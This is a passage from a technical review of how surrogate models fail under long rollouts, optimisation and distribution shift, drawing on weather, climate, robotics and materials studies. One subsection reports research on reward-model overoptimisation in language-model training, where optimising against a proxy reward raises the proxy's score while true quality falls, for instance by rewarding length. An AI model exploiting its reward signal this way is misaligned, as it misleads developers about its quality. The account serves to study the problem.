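Among the compressed copies in Singh's main comparison, one-step error had a rank correlation of +0.89 with 100-step error, although the one-step scores greatly understated the damage. Removing 30% of the weights caused no detectable change in how quickly small differences grew, so the copies differed mainly in the size of their one-step errors. The bound suggests that this is why one-step error ranked them reliably. Networks trained in different ways also differ in how they amplify errors, which a one-step test does not measure.

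Versions of one model saved during training can behave like the compressed copies. *Forces are not Enough* (2022) tested five such versions of an interatomic potential for salicylic acid. As training went on, the force error fell and the simulations became more stable, and from the third version onwards they lasted the full 300 picoseconds.

In a larger example, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, 2026) replaced the cloud calculations in a climate model with a network. They varied the amount of training data and the network's size but kept the design the same.

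| Test R² | Simulated time before instability |
|---|---|
| 0.674 | 5 days |
| 0.681 | 2 months |
| 0.694 | 4 months |
| 0.702 | 9 months |
| 0.713 | 2 years |
| 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 0.733 | 6 years |
| 0.741 to 0.746 (three networks) | At least 10 years |

Although only one pair of networks is out of order, Sarauer and colleagues conclude that the test score alone is a poor measure of stability. The table supports them in one respect, because no one could tell from R² values of 0.67 and 0.74 that the first network would run for five days and the second for ten years. The ranking also depended on a rule, applied to all the networks, that prevented negative amounts of water. Without it, simulations crashed within days.

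When two surrogates differ in design, the one that is more accurate one step ahead can perform worse when run. In *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (2020), a neural network was more accurate than a random forest on recorded data but unstable in the climate model. The forest probably remained stable because its outputs cannot leave the range of its training data.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 330 networks for each of nine designs. One design omitted dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Omitting it lowered the error on recorded data and in climate runs that finished, but more runs crashed. Lin and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting such differences may take about 100 runs per design.

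## Why does searching for a surrogate's best output expose its errors?

Training a walking controller inside a learned simulator, as in the previous section, is a kind of search. The optimiser tries many controllers and keeps those that do best in the simulator. Engineers also use surrogates to search for the car body with the least drag, and chemists use them to search for the most active molecule. All these searches favour inputs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

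Suppose 1,000 designs have the same true value, and the surrogate's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average error is zero and the RMSE is 1. But the design with the highest prediction is the one with the largest positive error, which averages 3.2 standard deviations. Searching more designs increases this expected error, even though the surrogate and its average error stay the same.

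| Designs searched | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) call this the "selection tax". They prove that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

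If the true values vary too, the search also finds better designs. When the true values have the same spread as the errors, the design with the highest prediction among 1,000 has an average prediction of 4.6, half of which is error. A wider search still improves the true value.

That reassuring result depends on errors being equally large everywhere, but they are usually larger where training data are sparse. Suppose 990 of the designs resemble the training data, with a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar, with a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The search now picks one of the unfamiliar designs about 98% of the time, so it does worse than choosing at random. A test on 100 random designs would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and its RMSE would then be about 0.1.

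Ma and Zhao also prove that a high R² does not guarantee that the search will return a good design. If 1,000 designs have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is exact except that it rates the worst design as the best, the search returns the worst design even though R² is 0.99. With a surrogate that underestimates every design by 10, the search returns the best design, despite an R² of about −1,200.

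### Designing from a fixed set of results

Offline model-based optimisation searches for a better design using only a fixed set of past results. The optimiser cannot check its proposals against the reference process during the search, so nothing corrects it when it enters a region where the surrogate is wrong. Staying close to the data only partly solves this, because a design that beats all the recorded ones usually has to differ from them.

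*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on eight such tasks. Each method produces 128 designs, the reference process scores them, and the benchmark records the best score. The simplest method fits a neural network to the data and then uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design to raise the network's prediction. The table compares this method with a "conservative" model on five of the tasks.

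| Task | Best recorded design | Gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences that bind a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Superconductors | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Body shape of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Body shape of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |

On four of the eight tasks, the best of the 128 designs proposed by gradient ascent was on average worse than a design already in the data. The conservative model improved on the designs in the data on all eight tasks.

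The conservative model comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. This shows where a search would go, and the designs it reaches enter the training loss:

½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction for the designs reached − average prediction for the recorded designs).

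Minimising this loss lowers the predictions for designs the search is moving towards, while the last term keeps the predictions for recorded designs from falling too. This requires no new reference calculations. Under simplifying assumptions about the network, Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs reached is no higher than their average true value. But if α is too large, the search cannot move away from the recorded designs at all. Restricting the search too much may explain why the method did worse than plain gradient ascent on superconductors.

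Other safeguards constrain the search rather than change the surrogate. *PairIT* (2026) trained a generator to propose improved versions of a starting molecule. Without a penalty for straying from that molecule, the generator converged on molecules that the property model scored too highly and that barely resembled the original. Some methods instead avoid inputs on which several surrogates disagree.

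The benchmark scores each method by the best of its 128 proposed designs, so a typical proposal may be much worse. Measuring the superconductors and molecules would require physical experiments, so *Design-Bench* scores them with a random forest instead. The superconductor forest has a rank correlation of 0.92 with held-out measurements, but this is itself an in-distribution score. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) tested three learned models used to score designed biological sequences and found all three inaccurate on held-out sequences. If the scoring model is inaccurate, a method could get the top score by finding designs that both its surrogate and the scoring model overrate.

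Theory suggests that average accuracy is the wrong target for these searches. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about a family of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A moderate number of samples is enough to learn any of these functions accurately on average. But no method can use those samples to guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples rarely reveal the feature that determines where the minimum lies. Qian and colleagues then prove that several standard algorithms, including gradient descent on convex functions, only need the surrogate to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes.

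### Controllers that exploit a simulator

A learned simulator may be accurate on nearly every recorded movement and still contain one error that a controller can use repeatedly, such as a contact with the ground that adds speed. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore train the simulator against the controllers, or policies, that people might train inside it. They look for the simulator that minimises

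the largest value, over all policies π, of |V(π) − V̂(π)|,

where V(π) is the total reward the policy earns in the real environment and V̂(π) is the total it earns in the simulator.

Nobody can try every policy, so Dann and colleagues train one in the real environment to find the simulator's errors, rewarding it at each step with an estimate of the simulator's one-step error. They add data from the states it reaches to the training set, retrain the simulator and repeat. Dataset aggregation, described earlier, does not deliberately seek errors in this way. Dann and colleagues also prove that, if small changes in state have only a limited effect on future reward, the largest value gap is at most a constant times the greatest total error any policy can collect.

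In one experiment, the initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as foot contacts and joint limits. The table gives the RMSE for three of the five simulated systems.

| System | Standard, all states | Policy-aware, all states | Standard, sensitive regions | Policy-aware, sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
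| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

Someone choosing by average error would have kept the standard simulator for the pendulum, even though its error in the sensitive regions was more than twice the alternative's. But the standard simulators were trained only on the initial data, so some of the improvement may come simply from more training data.

A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the "real" environment, itself a physics simulator. The standard method collected its data with a policy that sought high reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator. Policies from the policy-aware simulators came close to the best possible real reward on all four tasks, while those from the standard simulators failed on three. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so it is unclear how well the method would work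 for a walking robot.

### Reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models often want responses that people prefer, but asking people to judge every response would take too long. So they ask people to compare a limited number of response pairs, and train a reward model to predict which response a person would choose. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, and the developers then optimise the language model to score highly on it.

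In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

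They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's weights. The researchers measured the strength of both by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and optimised distributions of responses. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R closely followed these curves:

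- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases, the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, and further search lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

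If the proxy's errors had been random noise of equal size everywhere, the gold reward would have risen less but would not have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal validation loss performed equally well under optimisation, so validation loss may help to rank reward models, but it does not show where the peak is. Retraining the proxy during optimisation should also help, but by the paper's calculation the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds of retraining.

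*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the problem persists across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished responses.

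The newest result concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws, much like the 1,000 designs above. They prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

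Optimising beyond K ≈ ln M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit only slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

They tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a curve based on ln M and 0.571 for one based on M itself. Both this experiment and the 2022 study used a model as the gold standard, so neither measures how far the gold model departs from what people want.

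### Testing what the search returns

Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A test on 100 random candidates will miss the problem 90% of the time. But if the search picks a badly overrated candidate whenever one is available, a search over 1,000 candidates will fail 63% of the time. Ma and Zhao recommend testing the winners instead, by drawing a pool of candidates as large as the real search will use, letting the surrogate choose one, checking it against the reference process, and repeating. If none of 300 winners is badly overrated, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

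The study compared diagnostics on three tasks where every candidate's true value was known: tuning two kinds of machine-learning model and choosing a neural-network design. For 432 surrogates, it measured how far the surrogate's choice from 100 candidates fell short of the best available. The rank correlation between this shortfall and R² was 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the task and training data. The rank correlation between the shortfall and a test of the surrogate's winners was 0.80 to 0.94 when the test used 120 rounds, and 0.89 to 0.99 when it used many more. The highest correlations partly reflect the test's design, since a long enough test almost reproduces the search itself.

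The test also has to use the exact surrogate that will guide the search. Two linear models built the same way overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. But in searches over 1,000 candidates, the first model never overestimated its top-scoring candidate by that much, while the second always did.

Searching more candidates can make the winner either more or less likely to be overrated. On the neural-network task, the linear models' winners were overrated in 95% of searches over 100 candidates and in every search over 1,000. Some random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of random candidates, but their winners were overrated less often as the search widened, probably because neither type of model can predict a value outside the range of its training data.

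## Do learned weather and climate models hold up in conditions they never saw?

Weather forecasting is the best-observed practical use of surrogates, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. On most average scores, learned models now match or beat the best physics-based systems. But people most need warnings of extreme weather, which is rare in the training data or missing from it. Most of the models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and their training data cover only about four decades.

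### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet, a global weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five, removed. They then tested both versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

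The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Such a failure barely changes a global score because cyclones cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at about 0.5% of the grid points in climate simulations. If the error were the same everywhere, doubling it at those points would raise the global average by only 0.5%.

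Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, presumably because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

The 2024 rainfall in Dubai is a real example of the same ability. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a later study by Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast this rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation" and suggest that it may work when similar events have occurred elsewhere. A storm can therefore be unprecedented in its region and still lie within the source regime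 of a model trained on the whole globe. FourCastNet, however, could not infer the behaviour of Category 5 cyclones from weaker ones.

### Why a perfect forecast can miss records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Zhang and colleagues identified the record heat, cold and wind at each location in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, then tested forecasts of later events that broke those records. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

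*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. Suppose this average is 38°C for a certain kind of day, and the actual temperature varies around it unpredictably with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the record is 40°C, it falls on about 2.3% of such days. A forecast of 38°C is the best possible single number, but it is on average 2.4 degrees too low on days when the record falls and 3.3 degrees too low on days that beat the record by more than a degree. The error therefore grows with the margin even for a model that has learned everything it can.

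This argument explains why the error grows, but not why HRES did better. In the example, a single physics-based run would also vary around 38°C, independently of the real weather. It would predict records about as often as they occur, but on record days its forecast would still average 2.4 degrees too low.

For temperature, the choice of reference data may explain the difference. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, using two-day-ahead forecasts. On heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when the forecasts were also scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest error when they were scored against the analyses it starts from. For wind, HRES was more accurate on the observed records with either reference, so the choice of reference is less likely to explain the learned models' weakness there.

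### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible futures instead of a single average, so they can give a record a probability even when it is not the most likely outcome. To score such forecasts, Van Velthoven and colleagues use

the integral from u to infinity of (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz.

Here u is the old record, x is the actual temperature and F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature of z or lower. The term 1[x ≤ z] equals 1 if the actual temperature was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

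Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 10% chance of being 42°C and a 90% chance of being 39°C.

| Forecast chance of 42°C | Score if it reaches 39°C | Score if it reaches 42°C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correct forecast has the best average score, but someone who looked only at days when the record was broken would prefer the forecast that exaggerated the danger fivefold. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same effect in real forecasts. Physics-based models usually do better when the test includes only extremes that occurred, while learned models usually do better when the scoring penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.

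Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land for 2022. The table shows how much the learned ensembles improved this score two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference. The last column counts only the range more than two standard deviations beyond the record. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly extreme usually varies from year to year.

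| Record | Learned models | Improvement beyond the record | Improvement far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Cold | All four | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |
| Wind | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 | 16% to 19% | Positive for all three |
| Wind | GenCast-mini | −29% | −37% |

The heat result is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 observations were that far beyond a heat record, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often, so much of the learned models' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's ensemble had an 18% larger error than the physics-based one. The evidence for cold is better. On 203 observations far beyond a cold record, WeatherNext 2's average score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The learned models' advantage generally shrank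 at longer lead times, and two of them fell behind on the most extreme wind records in forecasts ten days ahead.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also covers 2022 but uses ECMWF's analyses as ground truth. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, so many of those misses came from easily corrected errors. The learned ensembles still scored better on records than the corrected physics-based ensemble when the test included false alarms.

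These studies reach a different conclusion from Zhang and colleagues about whether physics-based models forecast temperature records better. Much of the difference comes from comparing single forecasts in one case and ensembles in the other, and from the choice of score and reference. The studies do not contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local heat record may resemble weather that the model has seen elsewhere.

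### Better tracks, but weaker winds

Chalumeau and colleagues tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and an operational version of GenCast. Both had further training on ECMWF's analyses.

Each ensemble gives a range of possible positions for a storm. The researchers estimated how much probability each one placed around the storm's actual position, and compared this with the physics-based ensemble's probability.

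| Learned model | Storms compared | Storms where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN, 2025 | 41 | About 90% |

The comparison leaves out storms that too few ensemble members produced. In 2025, the learned models also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately, and their advantage in overall score was larger around cyclones than across the globe. But they underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned models may have learned to underestimate them from training on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

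The storms in this test were new, but the models had trained on decades of data that included strong cyclones. Good results therefore show that the models can forecast new storms of a kind they trained on. Sun and colleagues instead tested whether a model trained only on weaker storms could forecast Category 5 storms, which these results don't establish.

A model's average accuracy can hide rare failures, even on known kinds of storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

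### Generating storms beyond the record

A model may be able to generate an extreme storm on request even if it could not forecast one. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model, StormGen, on rainfall over southeast Texas. They withheld from training the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the first rainfall from each withheld storm and a general request for an extreme storm, and it generated 32 continuations of each storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

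When StormGen was given one hour of Harvey's rain, its median continuation dropped 268 millimetres on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. The model generally made storms too long and too wet, so although it can supply scenarios for testing flood defences, counting its storms would not give reliable estimates of how often such floods occur. Its results don't contradict the FourCastNet result, because StormGen was made to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the preceding weather.

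Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent to find small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make a weather model produce a more dangerous storm. The resulting storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. The search may have exploited the model's errors, so the result needs checking against an independent physics-based model.

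Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a surrogate on 100 years of output from a climate model and used it to simulate heat waves over France and the US Midwest. The climate model was fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers, so they could check the surrogate's extremes against it. The surrogate misjudged how often heat waves of a given strength occur, even those expected about once a decade.

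The surrogate was still useful for deciding which simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 copies of the climate model, repeatedly used the surrogate to forecast which were heading towards a heat wave, and duplicated those while stopping others. After correcting for this selection, they obtained accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. The surrogate only had to rank the simulations well, because the climate model computed the heat waves.

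### Warming the seas by two and four degrees

Accurate weather forecasts are weak evidence that a model has learned physics that would hold in another climate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to forecast the weather and another to predict earlier weather from later weather. The forecasts had useful skill for 9.1 days and the backward predictions for 6.5 days. Physical equations for the atmosphere fail quickly when run backwards, because processes that normally smooth out small errors then amplify them. So a network can predict accurately while behaving in a way that the physical equations do not allow.

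*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight learned models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and tests them in a different climate. Each model first simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, using the historical sea surface temperatures and sea ice. It then repeated the simulation with the sea surface 2 degrees warmer everywhere, and again with it 4 degrees warmer.

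Most of the learned models reproduced the average historical climate more closely than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4, although GFDL-CM4 was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained on ERA5. They also agreed fairly well on how the atmosphere responds to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. But their responses to uniformly warmer seas differed widely.

The table omits a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD. The temperature biases come from *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026). They are averages over land, so errors in different regions can cancel.

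| Model | Bias, 1979–2014 | Recent warming, 2015–2024 | Land response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | +0.07°C | Close to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | −0.19°C | Close to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14°C | Close to ERA5 | Warms, but without the extra land warming |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16°C | Close to ERA5 | Warms, but without the extra land warming |
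| ACE2.1-ERA5 | +0.09°C | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | +0.09°C | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | −0.47°C | Too weak | Cools |

Physics-based models and theory both indicate that land should warm more than the sea, so land cooling is implausible. The models' historical bias did little to predict this error. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle-1.3 had almost the same small historical bias as NeuralGCM-HRD, but their land response had the wrong sign.

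Recent warming was more informative, because the three models that underestimated it were the same three whose land cooled. This evidence is only suggestive, since a match this exact would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two ArchesWeather models count as one. DLESyM also had a small advantage on the recent period because its training data extended to mid-2016.

DLESyM responded plausibly without the physics-based core that NeuralGCM-HRD contains, so such a core was not necessary for a plausible response. Some models need a placeholder for sea temperature over land, and in several of them it stayed unchanged when the sea warmed. This created a contrast at the coast that was absent from the training data. The contrast does not explain the failures by itself, because ArchesWeather's land warmed even though it used such a placeholder, and ACE2.1-ERA5's land cooled without one.

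Landsberg and colleagues measured how much the models' land temperatures differed. Among five of the models, the variance was 0.73 squared degrees in the training period and 0.69 in the test period, 2015–2024. With seas 2 degrees warmer, it rose to 1.42, though leaving out individual models or years could bring it as low as 0.78. These five did not include cBottle-1.3 or MD-1.5, two of the models whose land cooled. So the models' disagreement in the test period did not indicate how much they would disagree in a warmer climate.

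### Why observations cannot settle the test

Nobody has observed an atmosphere above seas that are 4 degrees warmer everywhere, so Henn and colleagues can judge whether a model's response is plausible but can't measure its error. They have strong reason to reject a model in which land cools, but a plausible amount of land warming could still be wrong.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that the historical record cannot fill this gap because it contains only one course of climate change, in which several causes changed together. Suppose land warming equals sea warming plus half the change in greenhouse gases, in suitable units, and both causes rose by equal amounts in the past. A surrogate given both as inputs can then fit the record perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1.5.

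If the sea warms by 4 while greenhouse gases stay the same, the correct answer is 4. A surrogate with weights of 0 and 1.5 predicts 0, and one with weights of 3 and −1.5 predicts 12. The two-point example, where every training input was a multiple of (1, 1), had the same problem.

The AIMIP models did not receive carbon dioxide levels, because a model can use a steadily rising input to memorise when past events happened. But in this example, a surrogate that receives only sea temperature would learn a weight of 1.5, which wrongly includes the effect of the gases, and predict 6. That error makes land too warm, so it cannot explain why land cooled in three of the models.

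Researchers can instead train a surrogate on simulations from a physics-based climate model and test it on held-out simulations of warmer climates. This gives an exact error, but only relative to that climate model. Nobody can verify physics-based models in unobserved climates either, and their estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes differ. Future observations will show how well the models perform under the warming that actually occurs, but that warming will not repeat the AIMIP experiment, because it will be uneven and will come with changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols.

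## What can reveal the gap before target data exist?

Nobody can look up the correct answers for a much warmer climate. In engineering and chemistry, someone could usually compute them, but only by running the slow process the surrogate was meant to replace. Until target data exist, a builder has the surrogate, the source data and often a list of target inputs.

The recorded data are not enough to determine the error in the target regime. In the two-point example, matrices that fit every training input perfectly gave different outputs for (1, −1), and no calculation on the recorded data can show which output is right. We can check that the data contain nothing like (1, −1), which justifies a warning, but anything more precise requires an assumption about the target regime or some knowledge of its physics.

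### Distance from the training data

The simplest warning comes from measuring how far a new input x lies from the training inputs. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest training input, or the average over the closest few. The Mahalanobis distance is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. It measures distance in standard deviations, so a small step counts as large if the training data hardly vary in that direction.

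A large distance from the training data shows that the data do not cover an input, but the surrogate's prediction may still be accurate. Suppose the inputs in the two-point example have a standard deviation of 1 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1), and training again stops after 100 steps. An input 0.1 from the mean along (1, −1) and an input 10 from the mean along (1, 1) are both 10 standard deviations away. The surrogate's relative error is about 100% on the first and almost zero on the second.

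In the stellar-collapse code, 61% of the states the surrogate reached had a larger Mahalanobis distance than 99% of the real states. Thümmler and Kuroda tested this distance as an error detector using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.996 for large errors but only 0.66 when much smaller errors also counted as bad. The distance therefore detected imminent crashes well but was much less reliable for the small errors that build up into a drift.

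For molecules and materials, builders often measure distance between chemical descriptors or within a network's internal representation. In *Reliable machine learning deployment across domains in electrochemical energy storage materials*, Enninful and Khan (2026) measured such distances for 242 porous materials used in supercapacitors. They combined the distance with an uncertainty score, the spread of the predictions when random parts of the network are switched off. Their "safety maps" sort materials into safe, cautionary and unsafe groups.

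The two signals did not always agree. Some materials had close neighbours but high uncertainty, and a few without close neighbours had low uncertainty. Other materials had close neighbours with very different measured capacitances, although the uncertainty was not extreme, so a confident prediction could easily be wrong. Enninful and Khan mainly compared neighbouring materials with each other rather than predictions with measurements, so their maps show where predictions are risky but not how large the errors are.

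A learned distance can also hide a difference that matters. The matrix learned from multiples of (1, 1) maps both (1, −1) and (0, 0) to zero, so the distance between the two outputs is zero.

All these distances depend only on the inputs, so they cannot detect a physics shift. This is one reason geometric distance was a poor predictor of transfer between the car datasets.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

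A builder can also train several surrogates and use the standard deviation of their predictions, called the spread, as a measure of uncertainty. The predictions should differ more where the training data do not determine the answer.

A spread can rank errors correctly without giving their size. Suppose five predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and spreads of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The rank correlation is 1, but every error is 100 times the spread. If the spread were a calibrated standard deviation and the errors were normally distributed, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one spread of the prediction, but in this example none do.

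Singh found nearly this pattern in the released walking-robot simulator, which has five output heads on one shared network. At 100 steps, the spread between the heads had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation. Part of the correlation arises because error and spread both tend to grow along a rollout. Within a single rollout and at a fixed forecast depth, the correlation was 0.42.

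To cover 68% of outcomes, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps. A calibration check at one step would understate the problem. When training a controller, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread from the reward. A larger penalty weight could correct for a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but not by a factor that grows along the rollout.

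The ensemble's design is part of the cause. The heads share 89% of their parameters, and the released code feeds their average prediction back to all of them, so their differences cannot accumulate. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. Multiplying the original spread by a separate factor for each horizon brought coverage within ten percentage points of 68%. But the factors came from recorded outcomes, which a builder does not have for a new regime, and they worked less reliably on episodes the models had not trained on.

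The ranking can also fail outside the source regime. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained carbon potentials on graphene, graphite and diamond. They built 100-member ensembles in four ways: resampling the training data, switching off random nodes, changing the starting weights, and saving versions of one network during training. They then calculated properties far from the training data, including the energy of crystals under compression and stretching. The spread of the ensemble's predictions often levelled off or shrank as the error grew, possibly because these networks use the tanh function, which flattens for large inputs. Far from the data, each member's prediction and the spread between members may level off while the true energy keeps changing.

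An ensemble also cannot reveal an error that all its members share. With enough data, every straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6. An ensemble of these lines has no spread, even at x = 3, where every member is wrong by 6.17.

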